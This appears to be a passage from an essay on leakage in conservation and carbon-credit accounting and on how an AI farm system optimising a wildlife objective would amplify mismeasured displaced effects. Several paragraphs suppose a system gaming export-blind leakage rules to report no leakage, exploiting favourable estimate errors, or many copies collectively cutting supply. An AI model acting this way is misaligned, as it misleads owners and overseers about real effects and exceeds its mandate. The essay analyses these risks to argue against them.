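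Plan B is never the best, because C produces more wheat and more animals, so the owner can reject it without knowing anything about the wheat market. Compared with A, C gains 28,500 animals and gives up 2,400 tonnes of wheat, or about 11.9 animals per tonne. C is better if leakage, multiplied by the animals lost per replaced tonne, is less than 11.9. If the replacement land lost only 10 animals per tonne, C would be better even if other growers replaced all the wheat it gave up. If the owner thinks that 30 and 80 percent leakage are equally likely, A is better by an average of 1,200 animals, which is close to a tie.

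The table also leaves out the people who buy the wheat. At 30 percent leakage, other growers replace 720 of the 2,400 tonnes, and buyers do without the remaining 1,680. Low leakage is good for wildlife because buyers consume less. That may not matter much if the wheat would have gone into biofuel, but it matters a great deal if poor households would have eaten it, and an objective that counts only animals does not distinguish between the two cases.

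### Errors in measuring displaced effects

Carbon credits show how inaccurate an estimate can become when people's income depends on it. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combines six independent evaluations of 44 REDD+ forest projects. In 36 of the projects, less forest was lost than in comparable places, although the difference was statistically significant in only 12. But together the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates justify. The biggest issuers of credits account for much of this excess, and the average ratio for a single project was 4.1.

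To earn credits, each project had to predict how much forest would have disappeared without it. Its developers based the prediction on a reference area they had chosen. In the 17 projects that published maps of their reference areas, these areas were generally easier to reach than the project forests and had less tree cover at the start. Both features tend to go with faster clearing, although past deforestation rates in the reference areas and the project forests were not significantly different. The developers could also choose between several approved prediction methods. For most projects, a different method, or the same one with different settings, could have given a more credible figure. Both the developers and the certifiers had a financial incentive to produce more credits.

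Swinfield and colleagues want credits to depend on what happened in comparable forests after the project began, rather than on a forecast. They think independent assessment is essential but won't be enough. Even an honest forecast based on past deforestation can mislead if regions tend to join a scheme when they expect deforestation to fall.

These projects overestimated what would have happened inside their own boundaries, which is a different mistake from underestimating leakage. But a leakage estimate is unlikely to be more accurate, because it also depends on a comparison with a world in which the project never existed, and for land that the project doesn't manage and may not be able to identify.

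Offset projects may deduct too little for leakage. *Avoiding leakage from nature-based offsets by design* (Filewod and McCarney, 2023) found that certification rules typically allow deductions from 10 or 20 percent up to 70 percent, and that projects in a small random sample usually applied a figure near the bottom of the range. One forest project in British Columbia deducted about 11 percent from its recent credits, whereas the standard formula for market leakage gives about 69 percent. Another project started its calculation by excluding exports, although 87 percent of the lost output would have been exported.

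The 69 percent estimate could be wrong too. If the elasticities in the formula are off by a quarter, the result ranges from 58 to about 78 percent, and published elasticities for the region differ by far more than that. The formula also estimates displaced timber, which Daigneault and colleagues found in 2025 to be a poor guide to displaced carbon.

Whoever chooses the length of a study can influence its result. In simulations reported in the *Supplementary Materials for* a related preprint, harvest leakage began at 10 to 61 percent and generally fell as the measurement period grew longer, although it stayed much the same where owners protected forest permanently.

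Daigneault and colleagues' figures depend on the Global Timber Model, which assumes that forest owners plan decades ahead. Tim Searchinger and Steven Berry have criticised that assumption. Ohio State University (2024) defends the model, arguing that owners have to look ahead because trees take so long to grow. In *What Economics Does — or Doesn’t — Tell Us About the Climate Consequences of Using Wood*, the World Resources Institute, where Searchinger works, explains that it used a biophysical model to estimate the carbon impact of harvesting wood. The dispute matters here because the Global Timber Model's negative leakage figures depend on how other owners respond to prices. The Nature Conservancy says Daigneault and colleagues' results are already contributing to a new leakage tool for Verra, a certifier of carbon credits. An AI system trained to score well on such a tool would inherit the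 assumption that owners plan ahead, whether or not it is correct.

Analysts can also blame the wrong product. A global analysis by Wiebe and Wilcove linked habitat loss in Madagascar to US demand. Wyss Academy's *Getting the diagnosis right* (2026) describes a critique arguing that the analysis wrongly blamed the vanilla trade. The critics say the main cause is families clearing land to grow rice, while vanilla grows only in the north-east, often under trees. Wiebe and Wilcove responded in *Reply to: Overestimating outsourced biodiversity loss may misguide policy* (2026). If the critics are right, a purchasing system that used the analysis to avoid harm abroad would have stopped buying a fairly benign crop, and the clearing for rice would have continued.

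### Why a strong optimiser makes the errors worse

An unreliable estimate does limited damage if a person uses it to compare two or three plans. It does more if a system searches thousands of plans for the one with the best estimate. Write the estimate as

M = G + ξ

where G is the true effect of a plan and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. The plan with the highest M will usually have a fairly high G, but it will also tend to have a large error in its favour.

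*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a simple formula for how much of a plan's apparent gain is real. If a system picks the plan with the best estimated effect out of N, the apparent gain grows roughly in proportion to √(2 ln N). Only a share ρ² of that gain is real, where ρ is the correlation between the estimated and true effects.

Suppose the true effects of different plans on wildlife follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 animals, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 animals. Then ρ² is 0.2.

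| Plans searched | Apparent gain of the best-looking plan | Average true gain | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 | 11 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 86 | 17 | 69 |

Searching more plans still helps a little, but the overestimate grows faster than the true gain. This matters when the system weighs an uncertain benefit against a loss it knows precisely. If the best-looking of the 10,000 plans gives up a harvest that the owner values as much as 30 animals, the system will go ahead because it estimates a gain of 86 animals. On average, the owner ends up worse off by the equivalent of 13 animals.

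Errors that follow a bell curve are a mild case, because very large ones almost never occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They proved that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. If they are common enough, further optimisation can become useless or even harmful. Suppose 10 plans out of 10,000 look wonderful only because the trade model leaves out the country that would replace the lost wheat. Someone who considers 10 plans at random has about a 1 percent chance of seeing one of them, but a system that searches all 10,000 will find them all and choose one.

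El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed that the error is unrelated to the true effect. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) dropped this assumption and found that heavy optimisation can then be harmful in cases that had seemed less serious. Errors in estimating displaced harm are probably related to the harm itself, since records of farming and trade are often worst in the places with the most wildlife to lose.

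A capable system can create errors as well as find them. If the rules for measuring leakage ignore exports, the system can grow less of the crops the estate exports, keep growing the ones it sells at home, and report no leakage.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can't know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, because finding that point would require an exact description of what they want. Maier et al. recommend stopping optimisation early or limiting what the model can represent. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent pursuing a fixed and slightly wrong goal does worse than one acting at random. Their result concerns goals that score outcomes, such as the number of animals in the world, rather than goals that score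 the agent's actions directly.

Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can give valuable results. But if Maier and colleagues are right, nobody can calculate that amount beforehand. The proof also assumes an agent with an exact model of its environment, and no farm system has such a model of the world wheat market. For now, the more ordinary danger is a system that is good at finding favorable estimates but cannot detect when they are wrong.

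### Choosing actions that displace little

Filewod and McCarney propose designing carbon projects to avoid leakage instead of trying to measure it. They start from the requirement that every carbon project be additional, meaning it must achieve something that wouldn't have happened anyway. If a project does this by taking timber or food off the market, some market leakage is almost inevitable. If a study finds hardly any, the land may have been worth so little to its owner that it would have gone out of use even without the payment.

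Filewod and McCarney therefore prefer projects that leave the supply of goods unchanged, such as restoring abandoned land that would not recover by itself or producing the same amount of timber with lower emissions. Reducing demand can also work, though it may lower prices and lead other people to buy more. If a project does reduce supply, they want it to deduct an upper-bound estimate of leakage, which could be 100 percent for a small project whose product is easy to replace. They would not let buyers use its credits in place of actual cuts in emissions, but buyers could still use them for weaker claims if they disclosed the risk.

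This approach would rule out some good projects. By Filewod and McCarney's classification, 59 to 70 percent of the cheap ways to store carbon in nature carry a high risk of leakage. On the estate, a system that had to assume 100 percent leakage would calculate that Plan C does worse than Plan A by 25,500 animals, and would reject C even if actual leakage were 30 percent. Assuming 100 percent displacement could also understate the harm to wildlife, because the replacement land may lose more animals per tonne.

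But the approach makes some decisions easy. Suppose a neighbouring estate has 100 hectares of wet ground that yield 1 tonne and hold 5 animals per hectare. Restoring them gains 9,500 animals and gives up 100 tonnes. Even if other growers replace all 100 tonnes, and each tonne they produce displaces 22.5 animals, the loss elsewhere is only 2,250. The owner or an AI system could approve the restoration without estimating leakage.

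The *Science* essay by Balmford and colleagues also recommends treating precise leakage estimates with caution and focusing on preventing leakage. It proposes five remedies, most of which have a rough equivalent for a farm's AI system.

| Remedy for conservation projects | Equivalent for an AI objective |
|---|---|
| Report lost production and possible leakage | Record each tonne the system gives up, next to the wildlife it gains |
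| Reduce demand as production falls | None for a farm system; a system that runs a kitchen could waste less food |
| Conserve places where this displaces little production | Allow restraint only where the system gives up little output per animal gained |
| Raise yields in or near the project | Require total output to stay the same, so that land becomes free only as yields rise |
| Move lost production to places where it does less harm | Possible for an owner or authority with many sites, but not for a single farm |

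Reporting lost production is the easiest of these to adopt, because farmers already weigh their harvests. Yet many conservation projects don't consider leakage. In a survey of 100 people who work on tropical projects, 37 percent had never come across the idea, and fewer than half of the projects were trying to limit it. Balmford and colleagues add that a project reporting almost no lost production deserves a closer look, since it may have either prevented leakage or conserved nothing. The same applies to an AI system that reports a large gain for wildlife with no loss of harvest.

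Keeping total output constant is the most useful addition to the estate's objective. If better management raises yields by 10 percent, the estate can grow its 8,000 tonnes on 909 hectares and restore the other 91. This adds about 8,600 animals without displacing any wheat production. The gain is far smaller than the 28,500 promised under Plan C, but it doesn't depend on how anyone else responds. The rule has to prevent increases in output as well as decreases, because otherwise the owner could use the higher yields to grow and sell more wheat. The Gola Rainforest Project in Sierra Leone is based on similar reasoning. It helps nearby farmers grow more cocoa and staple crops while slowing deforestation.

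Leaving unproductive land to nature is easy to justify, but it can't protect everything. Balmford and colleagues give the example of tropical forest that people repeatedly clear to keep their claim to the land but never farm. The University of Cambridge adds abandoned shrimp farms, which could become mangroves again. But nature is most at risk on land that is both rich in wildlife and good for farming, and protecting that land does displace production.

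An AI system that manages a farm shouldn't try to reduce demand. It could do so only by influencing what other people buy, which is well beyond what the owner asked of it.

### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Leakage also provides an excuse for doing harm. A logger can argue that if one company leaves a forest alone, another company will cut down a different one. Sometimes this is correct, but it depends on two quantities. Let H be the harm that the activity causes here, L the share of the activity that others would replace, and k the harm per unit elsewhere divided by the harm per unit here. Stopping then prevents a total harm of

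H × (1 − L × k)

The excuse works only if L × k is at least close to 1. If production elsewhere does equal harm, k is 1, so others must replace nearly all the lost production. Some of the estimates that Filewod and McCarney review do come close to 100 percent. But at the 84 percent estimated for timber in the Pacific Northwest, the logging restrictions would still have prevented 16 percent of the harm if cutting a tree had done equal harm everywhere.

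When the harm elsewhere is smaller than the local gain, the excuse can fail even if others replace all the lost production. In the essay's Brazilian example, 80 percent of the benefit remains even if others replace all the soy. The excuse holds in the British example because the harm elsewhere is larger than the local gain.

Plan A loses 11.9 animals on the estate for each extra tonne it produces, and the replacement land loses 22.5, so k is about 1.9. At 80 percent leakage, L × k is about 1.5, and the owner can fairly say that growing the wheat elsewhere would be worse, but at 30 percent L × k is 0.57 and that claim would be wrong.

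People who use this excuse often compare the small harm they could prevent with their whole profit. Suppose a company gains 10 from an activity that does harm worth 100, and others would replace 80 percent of it with equal harm. Stopping prevents harm worth 20 and loses the company 10, so stopping is still better. Leakage would have to be above 90 percent for the company's gain to exceed the harm it could prevent. Even that is too generous to the company if its replacements would benefit as much as it does, because most of the gain to society would also remain if it stopped.

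The excuse is also unreliable when many systems use it together. Suppose copies of one AI system run nine tenths of the world's wheat farms, and each assumes that its neighbours will replace 80 percent of any output it gives up. That estimate is reasonable for a single farm. But if all the copies hold back and ignore the higher price, only the remaining tenth of farms can respond. With the elasticities used earlier (0.8 for supply and 0.2 for demand), leakage falls from 80 percent to about 29 percent.

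At 29 percent leakage, Plan C is better for wildlife on each of those farms. But if they all adopted it, the world's wheat harvest would initially fall by 27 percent, and it would still be about a fifth lower after other growers responded. The formula isn't reliable for changes this large, though the direction is clear enough. Prices would rise sharply, and competition authorities would have good reason to suspect a cartel. The developer of a farm system has no right to make that decision for everyone who eats wheat.

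Some harms should not be excused on the grounds that someone else would have caused them anyway. A thief can't justify stealing an unlocked bicycle by saying that somebody else would have taken it by evening. Likewise, a farm system that is forbidden to poison a neighbour's stream should obey that limit even if another farm upstream is about to poison it. Anthropic lets Claude consider how much its help adds to what people could get elsewhere, but not when a hard constraint applies.

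Incentives distort leakage estimates in both directions. A project that is paid for holding back earns more if the estimate is low, and a system that profits from harm has a better excuse if it is high. A sensible rule is to assume high leakage when someone claims credit for holding back and low leakage when someone uses it to excuse damage. This rule doesn't settle the choice between Plans A and C, because the answer depends on which plan the owner has to justify. To decide that, someone has to choose a starting point, such as current land use.

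### Matching the scope to the situation

A narrow objective with limits suits a farm where leakage is high, the replacement land would lose more wildlife, and the law protects nearby habitat. The estate at 80 percent leakage qualifies if the owner can't spend the extra profit on clearing the next valley. If nobody enforces such a law, the system needs at least a cap on the total area it farms, and only public rules can restrain neighbouring farms.

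Counting effects on the system's own site works best where people can survey those effects and where restraint reduces output only slightly, as on the wet ground. It also suits harms that don't shift elsewhere when the system prevents them. If the system keeps fertiliser out of a stream without reducing the harvest, no other farm has a reason to pollute more. Many of the most valuable improvements may be of this kind, and a developer can include them without first working out how much wheat production would shift to other farms.

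Displaced effects belong in the objective only if the system can estimate them well and somebody can check the estimates afterwards. The operator of a whole electricity grid might manage this, since it can see which power station replaces the one it shuts down. The operator of a wheat farm can't, so it is safer for people to use leakage estimates when they choose the farm's objective and to keep them out of the score that the system maximises every day. A person who sees that leakage might be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent knows that the choice between A and C is uncertain, whereas a system with a fixed figure of 55 percent in its score would search for plans that look good at that figure.

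A mistake does more damage when many systems share the same objective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares a clerk who misreads a page and places one bad order with an agent that repeats the mistake in every order the page influences, perhaps forty of them before anyone looks. A wrong leakage figure does little damage on one farm, but in ten thousand copies of the system it pushes every farm in the same direction. Ten thousand farmers would make different mistakes. This is a reason to account for displaced effects through public charges or land-use rules, which an authority can correct for all the farms at once.

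Finally, the system needs permission to act on whatever its objective counts. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that both lawyers and computer scientists want an agent to do what its principal desires "and no more". They argue that computer science has paid too little attention to the agent's loyalty and to the third parties it deals with. An owner who asks for a good harvest has probably given the system implied authority to buy seed. The owner is much less likely to have authorised it to give up 2,400 tonnes of wheat for the sake of wildlife, or to keep farming intensively for the sake of a forest abroad.

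A written contract can make the boundary clearer. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a contract that lists the outside things that count, such as financial ledgers, messages to third parties and security permissions. An action has a side effect if it changes what is likely to happen to something on the list, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't quickly and cheaply undo the change by itself. A pasture overseas would not normally be on such a list, so harm displaced there would go uncounted, but everyone who signs the contract would know that somebody else has to deal with it.

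The system can still inform decisions that it has no authority to make. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) recommends separating planning from acting, with stronger checks on actions that are irreversible or affect other people. On the estate, the system could work out Plan C, tell the owner how many tonnes the plan would give up and how the result changes with leakage, and leave the 300 hectares alone until the owner decides.
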